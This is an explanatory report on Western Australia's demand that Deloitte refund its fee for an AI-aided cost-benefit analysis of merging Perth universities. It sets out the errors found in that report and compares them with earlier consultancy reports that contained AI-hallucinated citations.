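# Western Australia's refund claim against Deloitte over an AI-aided university merger report

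## The university merger plan and the report Deloitte wrote for it

In October 2026 the government of Western Australia asked the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte for a refund for a study of merging three universities in Perth, the state capital. Readers had found incorrect references and cost totals in the study, and Deloitte had disclosed in the study that it used generative AI for some of the work. In November the state demanded the full A$166,000 fee back and suspended the firm for three months from two of the supplier panels that state agencies use to buy services, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

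The merger report is titled *University Sector Review: Rapid Cost-Benefit Analysis, Final Report 2025*. It was meant to inform a debate that was about four years old when Deloitte started work.

### From a scientist's proposal to a government plan

Western Australia has a little over three million people and four public universities: the University of Western Australia (UWA), Curtin University, Murdoch University and Edith Cowan University. Australian states own most of the country's public universities and establish them under state law, but the federal government controls nearly all of their funding and policy. A state can therefore merge its universities but cannot decide how many students the merged university may enrol.

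Peter Klinken, then the state's chief scientist, put the idea of a single state university to a parliamentary committee in 2021. Future Campus' *A Universities Merger is on in WA* quotes his reasoning that good rankings bring in students, whose fees pay for research, which lifts the rankings again. He called the reverse, with fewer students and less research money each time round, a "death spiral". Most of the later arguments for a merger are versions of this one.

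Two years later the state commissioned a formal review led by Sandra Harding, a former vice-chancellor (chief executive) of James Cook University in Queensland. In the terms of reference, the WA Government cited slow growth in enrolments and a shrinking share of competitive federal research grants, and asked Harding's panel to recommend a structure. The options included full amalgamation, a federation in which universities join but keep their identities, and looser consortia. The government deferred a cost-benefit analysis of the panel's proposal and a business case, the detailed plan required before any decision.

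Curtin, Edith Cowan and Murdoch told the panel that they opposed mergers, and Curtin saw "no advantage" in structural change and many risks, according to Times Higher Education's *Amid mergers, does size matter for Australian universities?* UWA was cautious, arguing that joint research ventures or a federation could bring the same research advantage. It also warned against mistaking a higher ranking gained by combining two institutions for one gained through better research. Harding's final report was due in August 2023, but as of April 2026 the government had not published it.

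The government revived the plan on 27 July 2025, when Tony Buti, the minister for tertiary and international education, announced a committee to do the cost-benefit analysis. Buti called this the "next stage" of the 2023 review, according to Times Higher Education's *University mergers proposal refloated in Australia’s west* (2025). Alannah MacTiernan, a former state minister, chaired the committee. Her deputies were Lisa Rodgers, who runs the Australian Council for Educational Research and once headed the state's education department, and Bruce Walker, an emeritus professor at Murdoch. The government ruled out merging Edith Cowan, which was about to open a new city-centre campus. Buti's office expected a final report by the end of the year.

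Western Australia had a nearby model in South Australia, which was about to open Adelaide University, a merger of two of its three public universities backed by A$465 million of state money. But the vice-chancellors there had campaigned for their merger, while most of those in Perth had campaigned against one. Murdoch welcomed the new study because it had always asked for a full cost-benefit analysis and business case before any change. Its spokeswoman predicted that the analysis would support having four separate universities.

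By April 2026 the government had received the study, which was late, and details of it had leaked. The news site WA Today reported that the study supported a merger in principle but did not choose between three options: UWA with Murdoch, UWA with Curtin, or all three together. Times Higher Education's *University merger ‘on the cards’ in Western Australia* (2026) relayed that account and described the study as "secretive". According to Future Campus' *WA Merger Recommendations On Minister’s Desk*, the acting minister, Paul Papalia, confirmed that the government had the report but gave no date for a decision.

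In October 2026 the government announced that it had chosen to prepare a business case for a three-way merger of Curtin, Murdoch and UWA, and it published Deloitte's merger report in support. In *Western Australia university merger moves a step closer* (2026), broadcast on the Perth radio station 6PR on 12 October, Buti argues for the plan. A steering committee led by Mark Barnaba, a business leader, is helping to develop the business case, and its findings are due by mid-2027.

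### What the state bought for A$166,000

Deloitte most likely supplied the economics for the MacTiernan committee's study, and MacTiernan and her deputies most likely drew their advice to the minister partly from its report. Michael West Media's *Magic pudding. Deloitte’s three-way $7B uni merger looks more like a takeover* (2026) reports that the state paid Deloitte in 2025 for an economic costing of the merger. Buti set up the committee that same year to lead a cost-benefit analysis, and the title page of Deloitte's report uses the same term. Deloitte also costed three merger options, the same number that WA Today had attributed to the committee's study in April. If so, Deloitte's report is one component of the study that the government received by April 2026, and its errors bear on the committee's advice too.

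It is less certain when Deloitte finished the report. The title gives 2025, which matches the committee's deadline, but the committee's study reportedly arrived after that deadline. Deloitte may have finished on time while the committee ran late, or the year may refer to the review rather than the report's delivery. Either way, the word "rapid" in the title looks accurate. If the state hired Deloitte for the committee's work, the firm had about five months at most, from the announcement in late July to the end of December.

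Deloitte's fee was small compared with the possible cost of a merger. Press coverage of the merger report put that cost at A$522 million, or about A$3,100 for every dollar the state spent on the analysis. This ratio has limited significance because the business case was always going to be the larger exercise, but it helps explain why the report was a quick first estimate. The government then used that estimate in public to argue for going ahead.

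Deloitte stated in the report that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread, according to *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). Deloitte did not list economic modelling among these uses. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text in answer to a request. A hallucination is false content that an AI model presents as fact, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist.

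### How a cost-benefit analysis works

A cost-benefit analysis compares a project's expected costs and benefits in money terms. The analyst lists the changes the project would cause, estimates a dollar value for each one in each future year, and converts those values into present-day terms. Economists call this conversion discounting, and it is needed because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar now. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a benefit of B dollars that arrives t years from now is worth B / 1.07^t dollars today.

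The benefit-cost ratio is the total of the discounted benefits divided by the total of the discounted costs. Above 1, benefits exceed costs.

In a hypothetical example, a town wants to merge its two libraries. The move costs A$1 million this year, and running one building instead of two saves A$300,000 a year for the following five years. The savings total A$1.5 million before discounting. At a 7% discount rate, the first year's saving is worth about A$280,000, the fifth year's about A$214,000, and all five together A$1.23 million. The benefit-cost ratio is 1.23, which is above 1, so the merger passes.

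If the move costs A$1.5 million instead, the ratio drops to 0.82 and the merger fails the test. The ratio also drops to 0.82 if the cost is unchanged but the yearly saving is A$200,000. The town can't learn from the calculation which of these will happen. Whoever calculates the ratio has to assume the savings, the costs and the discount rate, so the result is only as good as those assumptions.

An analyst normally counts benefits to everyone, not just to whoever pays for the project, and this matters for the Perth case. If library users save time because the new building is nearer the station, the analyst includes the dollar value of that time, although none of it goes into the town's budget. A project with a high ratio can therefore still lose money for the body that pays for it.

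### Three options, three cost scenarios and one large number

Deloitte worked through three options for combining the universities and gave each one a low, a medium and a high cost scenario, which makes nine cases in all. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes this layout. Within a case Deloitte split the costs into two periods, the spending up to "day 1", presumably the day the new university opens, and the spending over the following five years. The total for the case should simply be the sum of the two. (Several of the totals that readers later challenged were sums of this kind.)

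Using several scenarios is ordinary good practice. Nobody knows in advance what it will cost to combine three payrolls, three student record systems and three sets of degree rules, so a single figure would be falsely precise. A range of costs also lets readers check whether the project is still worthwhile if things go badly.

The one figure the public heard was Deloitte's estimate that the benefits of a merger would be up to 16 times its costs, which Times Higher Education reported under the headline *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026). To reach that ratio, the invented town would have to save about A$3.9 million a year from its A$1 million library move. "Up to" means that 16 is the top of a range and not Deloitte's central estimate, a qualification that is easily lost in a headline.

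If the 16-to-1 ratio and the A$522 million cost belong to the same scenario, the merger's benefits would be about A$8.4 billion. Michael West Media gave a figure of A$7.6 billion for the merger, which would roughly fit if it means benefits minus costs. The size of the headline claim explains why people looked for errors, but whether the claim holds despite them is a separate question.

"Pay for itself" is also imprecise because, as the library example shows, a ratio of 16 does not mean that the universities or the state treasury would get their money back 16 times. Who would pay was already in dispute. Premier Roger Cook suggested in October that the universities would have to fund the change themselves, while Curtin's vice-chancellor, Harlene Hayne, argued that taxpayers would pay, as 6PR's *'Communities thrive when they have choice'* (2026) reported.

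### Who wants the merger and who does not

Buti and Cook want the merger. Cook suggested in November 2025 that the state may have too many universities for its population, and said in April 2026 that mergers might be necessary to keep them sustainable and affordable. Buti complains that the universities waste energy on local rivalry when their real competitors are interstate and overseas. The government expects a merged university to attract more students and research money, raise completion rates and bring in more people from rural areas. MacTiernan has publicly argued for the merger since the announcement, and in 6PR's *Merging universities vital for Western Australia to compete and thrive, says MacTiernan* (2026) she said the data had changed her mind. Buti nonetheless maintains that the government has made no decision and that the business case will inform one.

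Hayne is the most prominent opponent. Her main argument concerns the loop that Klinken described in 2021, in which a merger is supposed to lift rankings and so attract students. She argues that better rankings cannot bring in many more students because the federal government now limits both domestic and international numbers. Hayne also points out that the merged university would have almost 120,000 students, around five times as many as a typical top-ranked one, according to Times Higher Education's *Proponents and detractors dig in over Western Australia merger*. On cost, she cites South Australia, where by her figures the merger of two universities could take up to A$650 million of state money by 2032 and another A$462 million from the universities' reserves, as Jagran Josh's *Curtin University Opposes Plan to Merge 3 Major Australian Universities* reported. That total is about twice the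 A$522 million given in coverage of Deloitte's report, even though South Australia's merger involves one fewer university.

Andrew Deeks, Murdoch's vice-chancellor, called the proposal absurd. He has since set out his objections in a 25-page paper that disputes the benefits more than the costs. He argues that the billions in projected benefits depend on assumed improvements that nobody has tested, and that if the improvements fail to appear, "the case collapses". He also objects that the government set aside the alternatives without evaluating them, and argues that universities that have climbed the rankings did so by incremental change.

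UWA's position has moved furthest. In 2023 it thought a federation might work just as well as a merger, but by late 2025 it said it was "very pleased" that the government had taken up the question. It had taken no official position on the merger by mid-October 2026, but its leaders were calling it an opportunity, according to UA.News' *Minister Buti to ask Deloitte to refund part of payment over errors*. Its vice-chancellor, Amit Chakma, has since gone further and argued that public research universities need to be large to pay for excellent research. His example is the University of Toronto, which has more than 100,000 students and outranks every university in Australia. This example shows that a very large university can rank highly, but not that merging three smaller ones would achieve the same result. To support the case for merging, Chakma relies on a longer list of past mergers, including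 the one that created the University of Manchester in 2004.

Public opposition to the plan has grown. In a November 2026 survey commissioned by the Curtin Student Guild, 54% of respondents opposed the merger and 19% supported it. In a similar survey in May, the figures were 34% and 21%. The guild's president opposes the merger, so the rise in opposition is probably better evidence than the level in either survey. Both the errors in Deloitte's report and the government's choice of the three-way merger became public between the surveys, so their effects on opinion can't be separated using these surveys.

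## Earlier consultancy reports with AI errors, 2025 to mid-2026

Deloitte was probably still working on the merger report when its review of an automated welfare-penalty system, written for Australia's federal government, was criticised for invented references. By October 2025 Deloitte had agreed to repay part of its fee for that review. A month later journalists found the same kind of error in a Deloitte report for a Canadian province. In 2026 similar errors turned up in publications by the other "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, KPMG and PwC.

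### A review of welfare penalties

Australia's federal employment department hired Deloitte on 23 December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte had to compare the system's computer code with the law and the department's policy, according to a letter from the firm that the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom-of-information law. A mistake in the system could affect many people, since the department issued nearly 350,000 payment suspensions in the first quarter of 2025 alone, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

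In its final report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte found "substantial issues" in how the system ran and could not assure the government that the system complied with the law.

Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte had credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. Crawford is a professor of public and constitutional law, and the book's title suggested a subject outside her field. Rudge thought the book was either a hallucination or "the world's best kept secret", according to the Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He found up to 20 errors in the 237-page report and alerted the press.

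On 22 August 2025 the Australian Financial Review asked about four of the references, in questions that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. Crawford had confirmed that she wrote neither of the two books attributed to her, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. Deloitte had cited one of the books on five different pages. A law journal article by Carolyn Adams appeared not to exist. Terry Carney had published an article in the journal issue that Deloitte named, but under a different title. Deloitte had cited the article to support a point about software design, but Carney's article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare.

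Deloitte had also invented a quotation from a judge. It appeared in a summary of Deanna Amato's Federal Court case against the government over "robo-debt", an earlier scheme that used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. Rudge considered this worse than the false books. The report was in effect an audit of legal compliance, and Deloitte had misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report.

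### How the false references got in

Deloitte explained the errors to the Department of Finance on 2 September. The employment department had approved one use of generative AI, a tool that helped to analyse the computer code. It was built on OpenAI's models and ran on the department's cloud account. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's in-house system, MyAssist, for what Deloitte called "publishing related tasks". They asked the software to shorten a finished summary of the Amato case. They also gave it the source list and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in a set style. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors and missed others.

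To complete a citation, the software has to supply any details missing from the draft, such as a title or page number, and it can supply false ones. Neither task required research, and perhaps nobody checked the results properly because shortening and formatting look like the safest jobs to give an AI model.

Deloitte was slow to tell its client any of this. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reported that the firm first assured the employment department that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only". The discovery of the invented quotation later contradicted that assurance. Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied on 8 September that nobody at Deloitte had told her department that AI was to blame. Deloitte withdrew its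 statement four days later.

### The refund and the corrected version

In the same letter, Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax. She argued that this payment had depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte agreed to repay the money, and an employment department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that it had done so.

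The sum is about 22% of the fee and reflects how the contract divided the payments rather than how much of the report was wrong. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, called for a refund of the full A$440,000.

The department published a corrected version on 3 October 2025, which Region noted was a Friday before a long weekend in much of the country. Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed the review that led to the corrections. The firm corrected the footnotes and reference list, revised the Amato summary, removed the invented quotation and added a disclosure that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

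This disclosure covered only the approved tool for analysing code and left out the use of ChatGPT and MyAssist on the citations and the court case. Readers of the corrected report would learn that Deloitte had used AI, but not how the false references got into the first version.

The chief risk officer's review did not catch everything either. On 3 February 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the corrected version of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) with another one. Its notice said this was "to address identified corrections", but the department did not list them there.

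### Whether the federal findings survived

Deloitte and the department both maintained that the substance of the report stood and that the recommendations had not changed. Rudge disagreed, partly because he found that Deloitte had replaced some single false references with five, six or even eight real ones. He took this as a sign that the claims in the text had never been based on any particular source, since Deloitte could otherwise have replaced each false reference with the real one.

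Rudge's argument fits poorly with Deloitte's statement to the Department of Finance that its staff gave the software a complete source list. If so, the right source for each claim should have been on that list, and Deloitte should not have needed several new ones. But the reviewers may have been cautious and added more sources than necessary. A claim written without a source can also still be true, especially if it is a general point of law that several scholars have made. Rudge's evidence therefore counts more against the way Deloitte wrote the report than against the report's recommendations.

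Deloitte's findings about the software rested mainly on comparing code with law and policy, a task in which academic references matter less. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) recounts that Rudge objected to that part too, arguing after the late disclosure that AI had done the core analysis and that nobody could trust recommendations based on it. The department, Deloitte's client, had agreed to this use of AI, but the public did not know about it. The department also had little reason to defend findings that embarrassed it, so its assurance carries some weight. Even the Greens, who wanted all the money back, cited Deloitte's findings as grounds for ending the payment suspensions.

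### What Deloitte and the federal government changed

Deloitte already had rules against what happened. In its letter of 2 September, it described training for every team member, including on the need to check AI output against source material. At that point the firm maintained that its staff had reviewed the output in line with the training. Six weeks later its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In that apology, Deloitte (2025) promised "appropriate actions" under its internal policies but named no new check on AI output.

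The known actions concerned staff. By December 2025 the partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, and the head of the employment department believed Deloitte had disciplined employees for failing to vet AI output. The source is *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review article reposted by Media Dragon.

The Department of Finance, which manages the panel through which federal agencies hire consultants, wrote to every agency that had used Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. On 27 October it also asked Deloitte how the firm had made sure that its other work contained no similar errors. The department was investigating whether Deloitte had breached the federal code of conduct for suppliers, which could have led to further repayments. That inquiry was still open in early December, and the department does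 not appear to have published a result.

The federal government could have imposed a stronger sanction. In August 2024 it suspended a research company, McNair yellowSquares, from the same panel, and it lifted the suspension only after a year and an independent investigation, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). No comparable federal suspension of Deloitte is publicly known.

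In November 2025 the federal government announced new rules on AI use by contractors. Suppliers on two large panels, including the one through which the employment department had hired Deloitte, would have to declare any planned use of AI when quoting for work. The government also planned contract clauses making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used generative AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* set deadlines of the end of 2025 for the declarations and early 2026 for the clauses.

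The panel's forms now include the declarations. An agency first decides whether a supplier may use AI, and if so, the supplier has to describe how it will be used. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) reminds officials that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive.

A declaration probably would not have prevented the errors in the federal report. Deloitte had told its client about one use of AI and obtained consent for it, then used other tools for other tasks at the end of the project. A declaration made at the start would probably have missed the later uses, because the staff may not yet have planned them. The clause on responsibility is more useful, since it stops a firm from blaming the software. Neither measure requires anyone to look up the references, and neither binds a state government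 such as Western Australia's.

### The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a plan for recruiting and keeping health workers in the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which was short of nurses and doctors. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), the province published the 526-page plan in May 2025 and paid nearly C$1.6 million for it in eight instalments.

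On 22 November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the research papers cited in the plan did not exist or appeared not to. Martha MacLeod, an emerita professor of nursing, denied writing a paper on the cost-effectiveness of a programme for retaining rural nurses, and said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy said that a paper listed under her name did not exist and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Deloitte had attributed a further paper to the Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy, whose owner confirmed that the journal had never published it.

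Deloitte Canada admitted that it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations but denied using it to write the plan. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* reported that the firm corrected the citations and stood by its recommendations. The province's health department also defended the plan, arguing that its long-term value lay in a model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations did not affect.

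That is a reasonable defence of the forecasts, but it does not cover the rest of the plan. Deloitte had used two of the false papers to support claims about saving money, one on retention incentives and the other on local recruitment.

The province asked Deloitte to check its own report. It also showed Deloitte a draft of its reply to the press, and the firm requested a small edit, according to emails described in Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. The health department said it had consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the review. In March 2026 the province was still "reviewing options" for compensation. A complaint to the provincial accounting regulator failed in May because the province had hired Deloitte's consulting company, which the regulator does not oversee.

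Newfoundland and Labrador's 2023 contract with Deloitte had no terms on AI. The province now requires bidders to declare whether and how they intend to use AI, and it may audit that use at any time, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

### Publications by EY, KPMG and PwC

The 2026 cases at the other three firms involved reports that the firms published to promote their own expertise. No client had paid for these reports, so there was no fee to refund.

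EY's Canadian firm recalled a report on customer loyalty schemes in May 2026. One investigation found that up to 60% of the report's references were hallucinations, according to AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial*. EY also gave inconsistent figures. In the summary, it valued the whole market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, with up to half of the points unused, but it then gave the same value for the unused points alone.

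KPMG withdrew a report on agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in June 2026. The Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the Financial Times that KPMG's descriptions of how they used AI were wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. Only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, as City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported. KPMG began an internal investigation and said that it expected staff to check AI output. How much of the report AI had produced remains unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). (This was separate from the scandal over confidential client information at KPMG in Australia.)

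In July 2026, similar errors came to light in four reports by PwC's Middle East firm. In one, PwC promoted a system called Citizen Pulse for analysing public feedback and claimed that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. None of the pages PwC cited mentioned the system, according to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. In another, PwC wrote that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the source it cited gave 3.58 million. The larger number matches the total number of electric cars sold in China since 2010. A web address in one footnote contained a tag showing that it had come from ChatGPT. PwC replied that it had quality controls and expected its staff to follow them, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*.

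GPTZero, which investigated both the KPMG and PwC reports, sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, so it profits from cases like these. Its estimates of the likelihood that AI wrote a given page deserve some caution. Its findings about references are easier to trust because anyone can check whether a cited article exists. The Financial Times also verified the errors in PwC's reports, according to The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026). GPTZero defined invented references fairly strictly. Only four citations across the PwC reports met its definition, although many others were flawed or did not support the claims they were cited for.

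### What Deloitte and the state could have known

The federal case unfolded during the months in which Deloitte most likely wrote the merger report.

| Date | Federal report and other cases | Merger report |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Deloitte completes the federal report | Buti announces the committee for the cost-benefit analysis |
| August–September 2025 | The press exposes false references, and Deloitte confirms that AI tools caused them | Deloitte probably at work |
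| October 2025 | Deloitte's refund becomes public and Gorton apologises | Deloitte probably at work |
| November 2025 | The Independent exposes the Canadian health plan | Deloitte probably at work |
| December 2025 | The federal inquiry into Deloitte's conduct is still open | The committee's deadline |
| April 2026 | | The state government has the committee's study |
| May–July 2026 | Errors emerge in EY, KPMG and PwC reports | The government is considering its decision |
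| October 2026 | | The government publishes the merger report |

Deloitte's leadership knew by 2 September 2025 that its staff had used AI on citations and a case summary, and that its reviewers had missed the resulting errors. The team on the merger report may not have known the details that early. But by mid-October the refund was international news and the chief executive had apologised, so everyone at Deloitte Australia had probably heard about it. The merger report was probably in progress when the Department of Finance asked later that month about errors in other engagements.

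Stanciuc reported that Deloitte nonetheless used generative AI for research and summaries in the merger report. Summarising was one of the two tasks that had gone wrong in the federal report, and gathering research arguably carries more risk than formatting citations for sources already on a list. Deloitte did disclose these uses in the merger report itself instead of waiting for a corrected version, so it seems to have become more open about using AI, though still not reliable at checking the results.

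The state had less inside knowledge but more time to check the report. If the merger report was part of the committee's study, the government had it for about six months before publishing it, and the federal refund was already public when the report arrived. Officials could have looked up a sample of the references in an afternoon. They had particular reason to, because the government was going to use the report to defend a plan that two of the three universities opposed.

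Clients had a poor record of catching such errors. The federal employment department published its report without noticing the false books, and the Department of Finance admitted it had learned of them from the media. The Canadian province left its plan online for six months before journalists checked the citations. Outsiders found the errors in both cases by looking up references and asking the supposed authors. By October 2026, critics of the Perth merger could use the same method on Deloitte's report.

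## The errors readers found in October 2026

Critics of the merger found faulty references in Deloitte's report within days of its figures reaching the press. Wrong cost totals in an appendix came to light about ten days later.

### From a Reddit post to the appendix

According to Stanciuc, the first public criticism of the references was a Reddit post. It most likely appeared by 16 October, when Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) covered reference errors "bearing the hallmarks of AI". Times Higher Education had reported the merger's projected costs and benefits four days earlier.

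The critics in the 16 October article also attacked Deloitte's assumptions and its "nice round numbers". A round number is not necessarily a mistake in the way that a reference leading to the wrong paper is, because it may be a reasonable guess in a rapid analysis.

The dispute reached the state parliament in mid-October. Basil Zempilas, the opposition leader, criticised the analysis, and Buti told parliament that Zempilas had privately supported the merger, which Zempilas denied. This exchange seems to have revealed no new errors. By then Deloitte had publicly said that the errors were minor and did not affect the conclusions, according to UA.News, which cited ABC News.

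On 22 October, Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credited "internet sleuths" with finding the errors and reported that the government had told Deloitte to change the report.

Guardian Australia then checked the cost tables in the appendix and published its results on 26 October. It found two totals that were wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars, as well as a ChatGPT tag in the link to a World Health Organization report. Stanciuc repeated one of the totals but noted that The Next Web had not checked the appendix, so her article does not independently confirm the error.

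Deloitte had therefore called the errors minor before the public knew about the wrong totals. It is a little surprising that the totals took longer to find, since adding two numbers is much easier than tracing a journal article. Perhaps people had learned from the federal report to check Deloitte's references, but few read as far as the appendix.

### Invented or misattributed references

Stanciuc described the references as pointing "to sources that do not exist", and UA.News called them hallucinated. Neither gave a number or named a nonexistent source. Both were summarising other outlets' reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence.

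One close reading of the reference list reportedly had a milder result, with all twenty DOIs leading to real papers. A DOI is a permanent code that links to one published work, so anyone can repeat this check in a few minutes.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A reference has several parts, such as the authors, title, journal, volume and DOI, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right. At least one of Deloitte's DOIs reportedly leads to a different paper from the one named beside it. If so, the DOI is real, but the named paper may not exist. Deloitte could have attached the wrong DOI to a real paper, or the software could have made up a title and attached a real DOI to it. A reader has to search for the title to find out which.

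Other errors are easier to classify. For example, Deloitte reportedly gave the wrong journal volume for one article. This is a misattributed reference, because the article exists and a persistent reader can still find it.

Two other works reportedly cannot be found, so they are the most likely to have been invented. But failing to find a work does not prove it was invented, especially if it is an unpublished paper or a web page that has since gone offline. Asking the supposed authors, as journalists did in the federal and Canadian cases, would probably settle the question.

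If all twenty DOIs do lead to real papers, Deloitte's reference list was probably not entirely invented. Publishers often number their articles in sequence, so some made-up DOIs lead to real papers by chance, but it is very unlikely that all twenty would. "Fake references" is therefore probably too strong a description of the whole list, though it may be accurate for a few entries. Many government reports and web pages have no DOI, so the check cannot show whether those sources exist.

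A misattributed reference can do as much damage as an invented one. To find an error like the one with Terry Carney's article in the federal report, someone has to read the paper and compare it with the claim, because looking up the DOI would not reveal the error.

### Curtin's old name

Deloitte reportedly called Curtin University "Curtin University of Technology" 55 times. The university has not used that name since 2010, according to UA.News.

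The use of Curtin's old name changes no figure, and no reader would have been confused about which university Deloitte meant. Plenty of older documents use that name, so a consultant or an AI model could have picked it up from one of them. But Curtin was one of only three universities in the study, and officials who work on higher education in Perth know its current name. The old name appears so many times in the final text that it seems nobody at Deloitte or in the government read the text closely.

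### Two totals that do not add up

The two wrong totals in the appendix concern different mergers and different scenarios, according to UA.News' summary of the Guardian's findings.

In the high-cost scenario, Deloitte estimated that merging Curtin and UWA would cost A$514 million up to day 1 and A$145 million over the following five years. These add up to A$659 million, but the printed total is A$399 million, which is A$260 million too low.

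In the low-cost scenario, the two amounts for the three-way merger are A$396 million and A$116 million. They add up to A$512 million, but the printed total is A$823 million, which is A$311 million too high.

Rounding can explain a difference of a million or so, but not differences this large. A cost missing from the table could explain why the three-way total is larger than its parts, but not why the Curtin and UWA total is smaller than the day-1 cost alone. Discounting could make a total smaller than its parts but never larger, so it could not explain the three-way total.

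The mistakes seem to be in the totals rather than the parts, although there are only two cases to compare. The parts look consistent with each other, with 78% of the cost falling before day 1 in the Curtin and UWA case and 77% in the three-way case. If the three-way total of A$823 million were correct and only one of its parts were wrong, the share before day 1 would be either 86% or 48%.

The wrong total makes the three-way merger look more expensive than it should, while the alternative of merging only Curtin and UWA looks cheaper. The errors therefore do not look like an attempt to favour the government's preferred plan.

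The three-way total should also have looked odd because a low-cost scenario would not normally exceed the merger's headline cost, A$522 million, by more than 50%. The figures may not be directly comparable, since one may be discounted and the other not, but a gap that large was a reason to check the sum.

### Were the low and high totals swapped?

Deloitte may have calculated the low-cost and high-cost totals correctly but printed each in the other's column, which would explain both errors.

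If this hypothesis is right, the correct totals are A$399 million for Curtin and UWA in the low-cost scenario and A$823 million for the three-way merger in the high-cost scenario. The full set of totals, in millions of Australian dollars, would then be as follows.

| Merger | Low-cost total | High-cost total | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtin and UWA | 399 (printed under high) | 659 (sum of the parts) | 1.65 |
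| Three-way | 512 (sum of the parts) | 823 (printed under low) | 1.61 |

These figures are consistent with each other. The high-cost total is larger than the low-cost total for both mergers, and combining three universities costs more than combining two in both scenarios. The proportional gap between the low and high totals is also about the same for each merger, as one would expect if Deloitte used similar assumptions for both. Two unrelated typing errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

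Anyone with the appendix can test the hypothesis. If it is right, two more totals should be wrong. The total for Curtin and UWA in the low-cost scenario should appear as A$659 million, beside parts that add up to about A$399 million. The total for the three-way merger in the high-cost scenario should appear as A$512 million, beside parts that add up to about A$823 million. If Deloitte reversed the whole row of totals, those for UWA and Murdoch should be swapped too, while every medium-cost total should be correct.

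UA.News mentions only two wrong totals, but a swap would produce at least four. This is slight evidence against a swap, although the Guardian may have chosen two examples from a longer list, or the summary may have left some out.

The main alternative explanation is that Deloitte updated the costs late in the project and left some old totals in place. The pattern in the table would then be a coincidence, so a swap seems more likely. A swap would also be less serious, because the underlying calculations could still be correct. If Deloitte left old totals in place, the report mixes two versions of the cost estimates, and readers would need to know which version Deloitte used for the benefit-cost ratios.

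## What Deloitte said about its use of AI, and which errors can be traced to it

News coverage mostly attributed the errors in the merger report to AI. Head Topics, for instance, wrote of "widespread artificial intelligence-generated errors" without distinguishing errors in the references from errors in the cost totals. The evidence that AI caused the errors is very good for one web link, fairly good for a few references and poor for the totals.

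### Deloitte's statement on AI

In section 4.8 of the merger report, Deloitte said it had used AI for research, summaries and proofreading. It reportedly also said that the report contained no AI outputs or AI drafting and that staff had checked everything.

The phrase "no AI outputs" is unclear, because a summary is an output. A consultant could ask ChatGPT to summarise ten papers on university mergers, then write a paragraph based on the summary. AI would not have drafted that paragraph, but the paragraph might repeat the summary's errors. Deloitte probably meant that nobody pasted AI text into the report. Even then, staff who accept corrections from an AI proofreading tool add small amounts of AI output to the text.

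The assurance about checking is easier to test. Anyone who opens a reference's DOI link and reads the title will notice if it leads to a different paper. Either Deloitte's staff did not check every reference, or their method could not find this kind of error.

### What the state's AI rules required

Deloitte most likely wrote the report in the second half of 2025, when Western Australia already had a policy on AI. The WA Government's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), updated in June 2025, applies to state agencies, the police and government-owned businesses, but does not list consultants among the bodies it covers. Under the policy, employees who use AI are responsible for the accuracy of their inputs and the AI's outputs, and people must be able to review and overrule AI-based decisions. Agencies must also disclose when they have used AI to produce an outcome that affects someone.

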